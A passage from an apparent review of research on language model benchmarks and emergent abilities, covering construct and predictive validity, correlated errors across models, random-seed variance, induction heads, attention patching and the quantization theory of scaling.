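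The pairs whose correlations stayed positive are more informative. MATH scores still correlated with scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and GSM8K scores with those on the programming test HumanEval. These may be real clusters of related skills, though 19 models are too few to be confident.

### Separating scale from ability

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Two tests of mathematics should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with a test of history. If all three correlate equally, the scores provide no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

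Kearns examined this in open models submitted to a public leaderboard by March 2025, using 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. In an ordinary factor analysis, 15 of the 19 tasks loaded most heavily on the largest factor. Parameter count accounted for about 47% of the variation in that factor.

Kearns suspected that the factor was mostly a stand-in for size, and built a model that separates size from ability. In this model, parameter count influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, and each test has its own error term. The relationship between capability and score is an S-shaped curve, rather than a straight line, that starts at chance and levels off near 100%. The three largest factors now accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, whereas a single factor had previously accounted for 72%.

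Kearns concludes that including size exposed the general factor as an illusion. But another result in the same thesis indicates that the S-shaped curve broke up the general factor and that size made little difference. When Kearns used the curve but left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split as with size included.

The new factors also still correlated with model size. One covered tasks that improve at smaller sizes, such as counting objects, and another covered tasks that only the largest models do well, such as tracking objects as they are swapped around. These factors could reflect different abilities, or tasks of similar difficulty might group together simply because their scores rise at similar sizes.

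Kearns predicted each score from parameter count and then correlated the residuals. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the similarity but far from all of it. The remaining correlation need not reflect a general ability, because this method treats two models with 7 billion parameters as equal even if one was trained on ten times as much text or had much more training on test-like material.

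Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. Date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for it lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no drop. A similar adjustment lowered Krakauer's figure from 90% to 77%. Neither adjustment isolates ability, since newer models tend to have more compute, better data and more preparation all at once. Companies also release small and large models on the same day, so differences in scale remain after the adjustment.

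### Do the scores predict other tasks?

A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores predict performance on something else. Zhu tested this by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11. A plain average of the other scores accounted for about 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors did better than the average with the linear methods that predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

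A single number therefore predicts well how a model will do on another test in the same collection. The three-factor result suggests that the number also leaves something out, even though the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Kearns's more elaborate model likewise beat a method based on principal components on 12 of 19 hidden tasks, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

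In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) asked whether commonsense benchmarks predict how well models do at tasks that need common sense. They tested 23 models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and on eight other tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and working out what a speaker is hinting at.

To see whether the benchmarks helped with unfamiliar models, the researchers fitted a predictor to five model families and tested it on the sixth. Commonsense scores helped most with False Beliefs, which has questions about characters who are mistaken about something, and TRIP, which involves judging whether events in short stories are physically possible. For accuracy on False Beliefs, predictions based on model size and scores on unrelated benchmarks were worse than guessing the average. Adding commonsense scores allowed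 the predictor to account for 48% of the variation. On TRIP, the figure rose from about 4% to 45%. Sarcasm scores remained unpredictable, and results on most other tasks depended on the metric.

The benchmarks' labels were a poor guide to which tasks they predicted. Matching pairs, such as a test of social common sense and a social task, correlated less strongly overall than mismatched pairs, such as the same test and a physical task. WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.88 with False Beliefs, while a paraphrased version had only 0.35. Some of WinoGrande's predictive power may therefore come from features of its original sentences, although paraphrasing can also change what a question tests.

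After the researchers controlled for size, family and performance on unrelated benchmarks, no link between a commonsense benchmark and an individual task remained statistically significant. With only 23 models, they could easily have missed a modest link. Still, the evidence supports a few specific predictions much better than it supports a general faculty of common sense.

### Agreement on wrong answers

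Two models that each score 80% may fail on the same questions or on different ones, so comparing their individual answers is a finer test of similarity than comparing their scores. Wrong answers are the most useful to compare, because accurate models will agree on most right answers however they work.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option MMLU questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a leaderboard where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

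Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a model that gets a question wrong picks the most tempting option 75% of the time and the other two 15% and 10% of the time. When two such models both get a question wrong, and their choices are independent, they will pick the same option 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² of the time, or about 60%. The average agreement on MMLU could in principle come entirely from how people wrote the questions. People's wrong answers on the same test would be a fairer baseline.

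Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate agreement, since two models that give the correct answer would count as making the same error. This is a particular worry with questions that every model misses. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that 37 models all missed 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU Pro. All 37 chose the same option on one of those questions, and 36 of them did on six others.

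Tempting wrong options and faulty answer keys cannot easily explain why some pairs of models agree much more than others. Kim and colleagues found higher agreement between models from the same company or with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies and architectures. These models may be converging on similar ways of answering, or the questions they still miss may have the most tempting wrong options.

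Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 stand out because they gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Separate training would be unlikely to produce such a close match, so a common origin is more plausible than two models independently developing the same mechanism.

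For most pairs, the cause is harder to identify. If models A and B both give 953 as the sum of 556 and 497, they may both add column by column and drop the carry from the tens to the hundreds. They may also have learned from the same faulty worked examples. Repeating the error on sums that appear nowhere in the training text would rule out simple recall, but shared examples could still have taught both models the same faulty method. If the models made the same errors after training on texts with no examples in common, shared examples could not be the reason.

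Shared data and a shared mechanism can also work together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would have scored about 95%.

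Suppose the web contains far more about another country's rule on some question than about Colombia's. The models could all give the foreign rule because they learned from the same lopsided text. Something inside each model would also have to favor the more familiar rule over the correct one, but their answers would match whether or not the same circuit produced that preference.

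## What changes inside a model when an ability appears

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one training run per model size. To find out what causes a jump, researchers can repeat the training many times with different random seeds, or examine the insides of copies of a model saved just before and after an ability appears. Both methods are expensive, so most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than GPT-3.

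### The same training, different results

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add long numbers, using 200 different seeds at each model size. The training examples had up to 35 digits and the test used 40, so a model had to learn a method that worked on longer numbers than those in its training data. To make this easier, the models wrote their answers starting from the last digit, and the examples included markers for digit positions.

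At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that did well on 40-digit numbers and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high at one size.

An invented example shows how gradual odds can produce a jump. Suppose a successful run scores 80% and a failed run scores 5%.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
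|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Second | 40% | 35% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Largest | 90% | 72.5% | 80% |

A developer who trains one model of each size has about a 68% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5% to 80%, which could come at any of the three steps up in size. The score also has a 28% chance of dropping at some point as the models grow, which could easily be mistaken for a strange effect of scale.

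Zhao and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models to count from one number to another, with 250 seeds per model size. As they made the models wider, average accuracy fell before it rose again. Successful runs kept improving with width, and the average fell only because fewer runs succeeded. Some of the U-shaped curves in published results could have the same cause.

Success in these experiments depended on a minimum model size as well as on chance. On addition, highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. On counting, every one-layer model, however wide, was nearly perfect at the lengths it had trained on and failed at twice that length. These thresholds were well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so the jump in a published curve may be a poor guide to the smallest model that could learn the task.

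The two groups also remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token in the answer. This measure is still demanding, since one badly predicted digit determines the score for the whole sum. They chose it because errors were so rare that an average would hide them.

### Relearning a multiple-choice test

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers used the 80 partly reset copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B mentioned earlier, each with half a billion parameters. Each copy had new random weights in its last attention layer and in the part that turns internal values into words. The training mixture combined MMLU questions with news text, and the researchers varied the share of each.

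With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required form. With 10%, the copies split into the two groups described earlier, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around or above 25%. Adding test-like material therefore raised the odds that a run would succeed, much as adding parameters did in the addition experiment. Benchmark pressure and chance can together produce a jump.

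The split at 10% remained when loss on MMLU answers replaced accuracy (p < 0.001). The loss also separated the low-scoring copies into groups that accuracy had hidden. The ordinary training loss of the same 80 copies formed one smooth cluster, so a developer could not have told from it alone which copies could do MMLU.

These copies shared all their lower layers, including whatever the original Qwen had learned about law or medicine, so the experiment is good evidence about how a model relearns to answer multiple-choice questions but weaker evidence about how it acquires the knowledge to answer them. A larger Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached the level of random guessing with 10% MMLU questions in its training data, but it also went through that data five times instead of twice, so size may not be the only reason.

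### Two rules that fit the same examples

Zhao and colleagues also studied a grammar task, turning statements into questions, in which successful training can lead to different rules. For "The dog can chase the cats that can't swim", a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and both rules give "Can the dog chase the cats that can't swim?" All the question examples in training were ambiguous like this.

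The rules give different results for "The dog that can't swim can run". Moving the main auxiliary gives the correct "Can the dog that can't swim run?" Moving the first one gives "Can't the dog that swim can run?" The researchers trained models with 80 seeds per setting and tested them on such sentences. They also varied how many statements in the training text had a clause embedded in the middle, which encourages the correct rule.

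When 90% of those statements had an embedded clause, most of the six-layer models scored 100% on the new sentences, but some scored 0%, which means they consistently applied the wrong rule. Either rule gives nearly all the right answers on the ambiguous sentences. Two models can therefore have the same design, training text and high score on a familiar test, and still have learned different procedures. Smaller three-layer models clustered around 70%, which suggests they had not settled on either rule.

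### How alike repeated runs are overall

Most broad measures are quite stable across training runs, although the results so far might suggest that outcomes are mostly down to chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new runs to the Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run had different starting weights and a different arrangement of the same text. On tests where the models beat chance, accuracy was consistent across runs, except for two runs of the largest model in which the training loss suddenly spiked.

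Individual answers varied more than the averages. Agreement between runs, measured by Cohen's kappa, settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two runs would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on about 62%. Runs can therefore differ a good deal in what they have learned even when the averages are stable. On the harder tests, including WinoGrande, all the models were still guessing, so the study could not show whether the abilities behind those tests arrive at random.

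Larger models may also vary less in what they predict. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different random seeds. The models became more alike early in training and then diverged. Later, all but the smaller models slowly became more alike again, and this happened faster in larger models. These results describe outputs, and two models can give similar probabilities for different internal reasons.

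### How an induction head works

The best-known example of a sudden internal change is the formation of induction heads, which let a model continue a pattern it has already seen in its prompt. If a news story mentions "Dr Okafor" and the word "Dr" appears again later, the model should predict "Okafor" next. More generally, given text of the form A B … A, it should predict B.

Two attention heads in different layers can do this together. When the model first reads "Okafor", a head in an earlier layer looks at the token before it and adds the information "Dr came before this" to the list of numbers for "Okafor". When "Dr" comes up again, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, searches the earlier text for a position marked as following "Dr". It finds "Okafor", copies the token's identity to the current position and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next.

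The procedure works for any A and B, even if they never appeared together in training. Researchers can therefore test for it with a repeated sequence of random tokens. They measure how much attention a head gives to the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared, and call the average the prefix-matching score. A high score shows that the head attends to the right token, but a separate test is needed to show whether this helps the model predict that token.

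### A sudden change early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked 34 transformers at the AI company Anthropic, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this advantage grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of loss. In the main series of models, the increase came between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. An advantage of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token a probability about 50% higher at the 500th position than at the 50th.

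Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss also showed a bump, which is unusual because most abilities contribute too little to the total loss to affect its shape. One-layer models had no bump, and their in-context learning did not improve suddenly, as expected if the procedure needs two layers.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the design of some small models so that each head could blend in information from the previous token, which let a single layer do the work of both heads. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. When they removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared.

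For the large models, the evidence is a coincidence in timing, and other internal changes could have happened in the same period. The researchers saved only about 15 copies of each model, at increasingly long intervals, and did not remove heads from them. They trained each model once, and models trained on the same collection of text saw it in the same order. The researchers called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

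This jump also differs from those on most emergence graphs because it happens during training and in nearly every model. A small two-layer model ended up with about the same advantage at the 500th token as one with 13 billion parameters. Induction heads may have been necessary for GPT-3 to learn addition from examples in its prompt, but their formation cannot explain why only the larger versions succeeded.

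### What happens without the sudden change

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might produce most in-context learning, including on tasks that involve more than copying. For example, they found a head in their largest model that met the definition of an induction head and also matched words across English, French and German.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the idea by making copying less useful during training. They trained two versions of a billion-parameter model on the same text. For one version, they ignored the loss on every token that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair, which was about 32% of the tokens.

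After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model correctly continued a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the altered model. A third model, for which the researchers ignored the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5%, so the altered model's poor copying was not caused by having fewer tokens to learn from. In the ordinary model, the prefix-matching scores of 12 heads rose sharply above 80% early in training and later declined. In the altered model, only one head passed 80%, and it developed gradually.

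The altered model still learned tasks whose answers it could not copy. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:", a model should answer "Nairobi". Over 34 tasks of this general type, the altered model scored 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. Some prompts happened to include the right answer among their examples. When the researchers prevented this, the altered model scored higher, at 22.1%, than the ordinary one, at 15.1%. Both models began to learn these tasks at about the same time.

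So the sudden change seems to matter mainly for copying, and other kinds of in-context learning can develop without it. The measure that Olsson and colleagues used did not separate copying from these other kinds, because ordinary text contains so much repetition. When Şahin and colleagues looked only at tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared too. An internal change can coincide with a jump in performance without explaining every ability that appears around that time.

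This result is limited because scores were low on many of the tasks and the main comparison used one seed, though two further seeds and a larger model showed similar trends. The altered model also kept some ability to copy, so the experiment does not show what would happen without any induction.

### When induction heads form

If induction heads form in so many models, one might ask whether their developers did something to encourage them. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that ordinary training settings predict the timing very well. Their formula is

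N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where N is the number of tokens a model has seen when the heads begin to form, B is the number of text sequences it processes before each update, C is the length of each sequence in tokens, and T is a constant of roughly 570,000. Doubling B delays the heads by about 55% in tokens, and doubling C by about 30%. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with what happened in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding model size did not improve them significantly. Repeating six of the setups with three seeds each made little difference to the timing.

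The heads also depended on the training text. They became weaker when the researchers chose passages with fewer repeated pairs of tokens, and with few enough repeats they did not form. Written language often repeats names and phrases, so any developer who trains a transformer on it will probably get induction heads, whichever benchmarks the developer cares about. Induction heads are therefore a good candidate for a mechanism that many models share without benchmark pressure. Other abilities appear at less regular times in training.

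### Abilities that arrive at different times

Baherwani and colleagues used the same Pythia runs as van der Wal and colleagues, with ten seeds at each of the five sizes. EleutherAI and its collaborators had saved each model during training, mostly every 1,000 steps, up to step 143,000, so researchers could find roughly when an ability appeared and compare the model just before and just after.

In one task, the prompt listed the digits from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8. A model had the ability if it gave 9 the highest probability as the next token. All ten runs of the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learned this, but at very different points in training. Some runs of the smaller models never learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The researchers saw the same general pattern when a model had to complete a word that had appeared before, continue a numbered list,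 or work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something.

In each case, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The critique of metrics does not explain this rise, because probability is not an all-or-nothing score. The change may have been less abrupt than it looks, though, since 1,000 steps of Pythia training cover about 2 billion tokens, and a change that took most of that time could still look like a single leap.

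These results also suggest how a jump in ability during training can become a jump between model sizes. Suppose a large model would learn a task by step 40,000 and a small one by step 200,000. If the developer stops training both at step 143,000, the large model has the ability and the small one appears to lack it. The gap between them would reflect how long each takes to learn the task, even though both could learn it.

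### Giving an earlier model later attention

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues used the patching test mentioned earlier, which replaces the attention patterns in the copy from just before the leap with those from just after it. They patched one attention head at a time to see which heads most raised the probability of the right token.

On the digit task, the important heads included the previous-token head and the copying head described earlier. Both had spread their attention almost evenly before the leap. When the researchers patched the attention patterns of the top 16 heads together from the later copy of the model into the earlier one, the earlier copy recovered most of the later copy's performance. Patching fewer heads had a weaker effect.

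The experiment replaced only the heads' attention patterns. The information the heads passed on still came from the earlier copy, as did the MLPs that processed it, so most of what the model needed must already have been in place. The researchers changed one thing and the ability appeared early, which is much stronger evidence for an internal cause than two changes happening at the same time would be.

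The choice of heads makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. The researchers ranked the heads by how much they helped on a particular prompt, then patched the best ones on that same prompt. Choosing the heads on one set of prompts and patching them on another would be a stricter test. The researchers also compared the top 16 heads across different prompts for the copying task, using runs of the 410-million-parameter model that could solve all the prompts. On average, the sets overlapped nearly five times as much as randomly chosen sets would. In one run, though, the overlap was only about 1.4 times the random level, so even a single model may not use the same heads for every example of a task.

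Different prompts for the same task also became solvable at different times, so the average over a whole benchmark might still rise smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that the same happens with training loss. Their method groups examples by when the model's loss on them changes, and they found clusters of related examples that improved together while the overall loss curve stayed smooth.

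### A task with a known right pattern

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built artificial tasks where they did. In the sparse linear-map task, a model reads a row of 16 random zeros and ones and must produce a second row of 16. Each digit in the second row depends on three particular digits in the first. It is 1 if an odd number of those three are ones, and 0 otherwise. For example, if a digit depends on the 2nd, 5th and 11th digits of the first row, and those are 1, 0 and 1, it is 0. The three positions for each digit stay the same throughout training, but the model has to discover them.

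There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16. A model that uses only two of the right positions can do no better than guessing, because the digit in the remaining position can still make the total odd or even. This is one reason to expect a long stretch without visible progress followed by a sudden improvement.

Researchers saw the overall loss of a transformer with one layer and eight heads fall in steps. They tracked the loss on individual outputs and found that each step came from learning the rule for one more output. For the output they examined closely, two heads focused on the right digits just as its loss dropped to zero. Models trained from different seeds learned the outputs in a different order and at different times.

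The researchers then helped the model with the hard part of the problem, finding the relevant digits, by adding a constant to the attention scores for the correct positions during training. This pushed every head to attend to those positions, and the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In a harder version, with eight relevant digits for each output, a normal model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with the added constant learned the task in fewer than 1,000. Working out whether the total was odd or even was evidently easy once the model attended to the right digits.

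A second task used cellular automata, in which each new cell depends on a small window of neighbouring cells in the previous row. The right attention pattern is simple, but models took longer to make any progress with longer rows. With rows of 512 cells, they made none in 10,000 training steps. Pushing attention toward the right window cut the wait to about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, had earlier compared a similar intervention with alternatives. Their model had to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. When they gave a new model the attention weights of a fully trained one, it learned the rest without a long delay. Giving it the trained MLP or token representations instead did not remove the delay. They also found that attention improved gradually while the loss was still flat. A mechanism that seems to appear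 when the score jumps may therefore have been forming slowly before then.

### Why larger models might learn sooner

In the artificial tasks, models with more attention heads generally learned better. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head acts as a more or less independent search for a useful pattern, so more heads mean more chances to find it. As an invented example, if each head had a 5% chance of finding the pattern by a certain step, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 34% with 8 heads, 56% with 16 and 81% with 32. Size could therefore gradually raise the odds of a sudden success, as it did in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

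Adding parameters as extra layers helps on some tasks but not others. On the linear-map task, transformers with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn what a single-layer transformer could learn reliably. On the cellular automata, a single layer was not enough when there were many possible rules, and deeper models did better.

Training data can also make an ability appear earlier. In a small experiment with four seeds, Baherwani and colleagues trained Pythia-sized models first on artificial sequences that contained no human language, and then on web text. These models learned to complete repeated words earlier than models trained only on web text, but they did not consistently learn to continue numbered lists earlier. The artificial sequences did not resemble any benchmark, so preparing a model for a test is only one way that data can change when an ability appears.

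### From small models to large ones

The Pythia models in these experiments have fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks involve predicting one token in a simple pattern. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings carry over to more sophisticated abilities and larger models. None of these studies patched attention patterns to make a model solve GSM8K problems or answer questions about law. Those tasks need many steps or a large store of facts, and a missing attention pattern may be only one of several reasons a small model fails at them.

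The ten seeds also come from one model family, with the same design and training data. If every run needs a head that attends to the previous token, the change does not depend on one particular set of starting weights, but a model from another company, trained on other text, might still solve the problem differently.

There is some evidence that models with the same ability may not share the same mechanism. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found attention heads with very high prefix-matching scores in all eight small open models it examined. Switching off the highest-scoring head in each model clearly impaired copying in Meta's OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but the effect was weak or not statistically significant in OpenAI's GPT-2 family. Other heads in the GPT-2 models may have compensated, so this does not prove that those models copy by a different mechanism. Switching off the MLP in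 the same layer impaired copying at least as much as switching off the head, which suggests that the head is only part of the mechanism.

Olsson and colleagues had already seen signs of a second method in GPT-2. In the usual method, the model marks "Okafor" as the word that came after "Dr". In the other, when the model reaches "Dr" again, a head attends to the first "Dr" and copies its position in the text, say 12. The induction head then attends to position 13, which holds "Okafor". Both methods attend to the same word and make the same prediction, so they would get the same prefix-matching score. Broadly, they share an algorithm, which is to find the last occurrence and predict what followed, but they search in different ways.

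## How a shared training objective could give many models the same abilities

Induction heads probably form in many models because they help predict ordinary text, and other abilities may be common for the same reason. Developers pretrain language models to predict the next token, mostly on text from the web, so any skill that makes many tokens easier to predict will lower the loss in all of these models.

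### Similar models learn in a similar order

The effect also appears in models other than transformers. For *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained a transformer and two models of other designs, Mamba and RWKV, which keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention heads. They trained all three on the same web pages in the same order, with the same tokenizer and six seeds each. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, the models' word probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93, across designs as well as seeds. Since two of the designs have no attention heads, models can make very similar predictions without having the same components.

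The models also went through the same phases. Their predictions first reflected how common each word is, then which words tend to follow the previous one, then longer sequences of up to five words. Pythia models trained on a different collection of text showed the same pattern. The training objective plausibly explains this order, because knowing which words are common helps with every prediction, while knowing a particular five-word phrase helps only when that phrase comes up.

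Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for a common order in which models learn abilities. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They then tested copies of ten models saved during training and noted when each model first passed 80% on each task. The models came from the OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Pythia and LLM360 projects and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Copying came early in every model, translation later and multistep arithmetic later still. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and never fell below 0.64.

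A model's size seems to have mattered more than who developed it. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had a correlation of 0.92 with Pythia-1.4B, which another group trained on different text, but only 0.72 with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Benchmark pressure is unlikely to explain the common order, because the researchers built the tasks themselves.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks from the average, though. Tasks that a model never learned all tied for last place, so two models could agree just by failing at the same tasks. The correlations also dropped substantially when the researchers defined success relative to each model's own best score. And a common order may only reflect difficulty, since almost any learner would be able to capitalise a word before it could do multistep arithmetic, whatever procedure it used for either.

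### How many sudden steps make a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) connects this order of learning to the smooth fall in loss. The paper proposes that networks learn separate skills, called quanta, each of which might be a fact or a small procedure. It assumes that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that networks learn the most frequently used skills first. It also assumes that the frequencies follow a power law, so a few skills come up constantly and a great many come up rarely.

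Number the skills from most to least used. The share of predictions that need skill k is

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is positive and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose a prediction has an average loss of b if the network lacks the skill it needs, and a if the network has it. After the first n skills, the average loss over all predictions is

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

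The last step replaces the sum with an integral. The loss above a therefore falls smoothly as a power of n, even though the model learns each skill all at once.

Suppose α is 1, a is 0 and b is 1. The loss is then the share of predictions that need a skill the network lacks.

| Skills learned | Loss | Drop in loss from the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.152 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.00006 |
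| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.0000006 |

Learning the 101st skill lowers the loss only from 0.00605 to 0.00599. But if every question on a benchmark depends on that skill alone, the model goes from failing to passing in the same step. Scores would rise gradually on a benchmark whose questions draw on skills scattered through the list.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, grows in proportion to model size, so loss falls as the same power of size as of n. For most of the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent α of about 0.083, so a model ten times larger has about 17% less loss.

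The theory would explain why separately built models gain the same abilities. Predicting similar text requires the same skills about equally often, so models of similar size from two companies should have learned roughly the same skills. They might still carry out each skill with different algorithms.

### How well the theory fits

Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly while the total loss fell smoothly. This shows that the theory can work when the data has the right structure, but the researchers had built that structure into the problem.

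Results on real text were less clear. In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes, not just one. That fits the theory if most predictions use several skills, but the researchers concede that learning might be gradual. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how the loss on each depended on the model's parameters, hoping each group would represent a skill. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24. The theory predicted 1.08, and the difference is within their margin of error of at least 0.2.

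Larger experiments have since added support for the theory. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token and took its midpoint as the time when the model learned that token. Many tokens had early midpoints, and the number with later ones fell roughly as a power law. Using these times and one average curve shape, they closely reconstructed how fast the total loss fell. Because fitting one S-curve per token assumes one main learning event, the result is weaker evidence that learning happens in single steps.

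They also changed the training data partway through a run, giving more weight to passages with many tokens that a reference model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Validation loss then fell 11% faster, which suggests that learning times depend partly on the developer's choice of data.

A smooth loss curve does not by itself confirm the theory. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points, where each step went to a randomly chosen neighbour. The data contained no power law, yet the loss still followed one as the models and datasets grew. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model also usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training.

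The order in which models learn skills is a more direct test of the theory. The theory would be doubtful if models trained on the same text learned equally frequent skills at very different times, or often learned rare skills before common ones. Wang and colleagues show examples of tokens that three runs with different seeds learned at nearly the same time. But the ten Pythia runs described earlier learned to continue a list of digits at widely different points in training. Frequency may determine the typical order, and chance may determine when a particular run develops the attention pattern that a skill requires.

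Model builders already use the theory. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a design that can express more kinds of computation might improve faster with scale. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that the supply of text limits how many rare skills a model can learn, since rereading the same text does not add new ones. If so, two equally large models could still differ in their rarest abilities because one was trained on more varied text.

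A rival theory is that models share abilities because they share an architecture. In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove that a model's performance approaches a limit as size, data and training grow, provided its layers meet certain conditions. They conclude that designs like GPT-2 meet these conditions and designs like GPT-1 do not. The widespread use of similar transformers could then help explain shared abilities, but the theory covers overall performance and doesn't predict which ability will appear at which size.

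### When a task needs several skills at once

The quantization model treats skills as independent, but most tasks combine several. If those skills succeed or fail independently, the p^L formula applies again, with skills in place of tokens, so the score can jump even though each skill improves steadily. A softer metric may not remove the jump, because a component skill can improve without changing a wrong answer in any detectable way.

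Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, ask how quickly models should become competent at such combinations. They assume that understanding each passage of text requires a random handful of skills. For example, a reader needs grammar, a sense of cause and effect, and some knowledge of demonstrations to tell who "they" are in "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Arora and Goyal also assume that a model's mistakes on comprehension questions track its excess loss, the part of its loss not due to the natural unpredictability of language. Under published scaling laws, training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text roughly halves its excess loss.

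Their main argument relies on joining passages together. If a model makes mistakes on 10% of passages and we join the passages in random pairs, at most 20% of the pairs contain a mistake. If a tenfold scale-up then reduces the mistakes to 5% of passages, at most 10% of the pairs contain one.

Each joined pair of passages needs twice as many skills as a single passage, and we can treat these skills as a random collection of two-skill combinations. The mathematics that guaranteed a certain competence at single skills when the model got 10% of passages wrong now guarantees the same competence at pairs of skills. A second tenfold scale-up extends the guarantee to combinations of four skills, and a third extends it to combinations of eight.

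With 10,000 basic skills, there are about 10³² ordered combinations of eight. A training set of 10¹³ tokens could contain only a tiny fraction of them. If the theory is right, models A and B could both solve a kind of problem that was absent from both training sets and that neither developer had prepared for. The theory does not explain how a model combines skills, so A and B might combine them differently.

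Evidence on whether models solve composite tasks by combining simpler skills is mixed. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that the composite task appeared no earlier than its components in 54 of 76 cases, before one component in 19, and before both in three. A model cannot build on a skill it lacks, so in those 22 cases it must have either solved the composite task another way or had a component skill that the test failed to detect.

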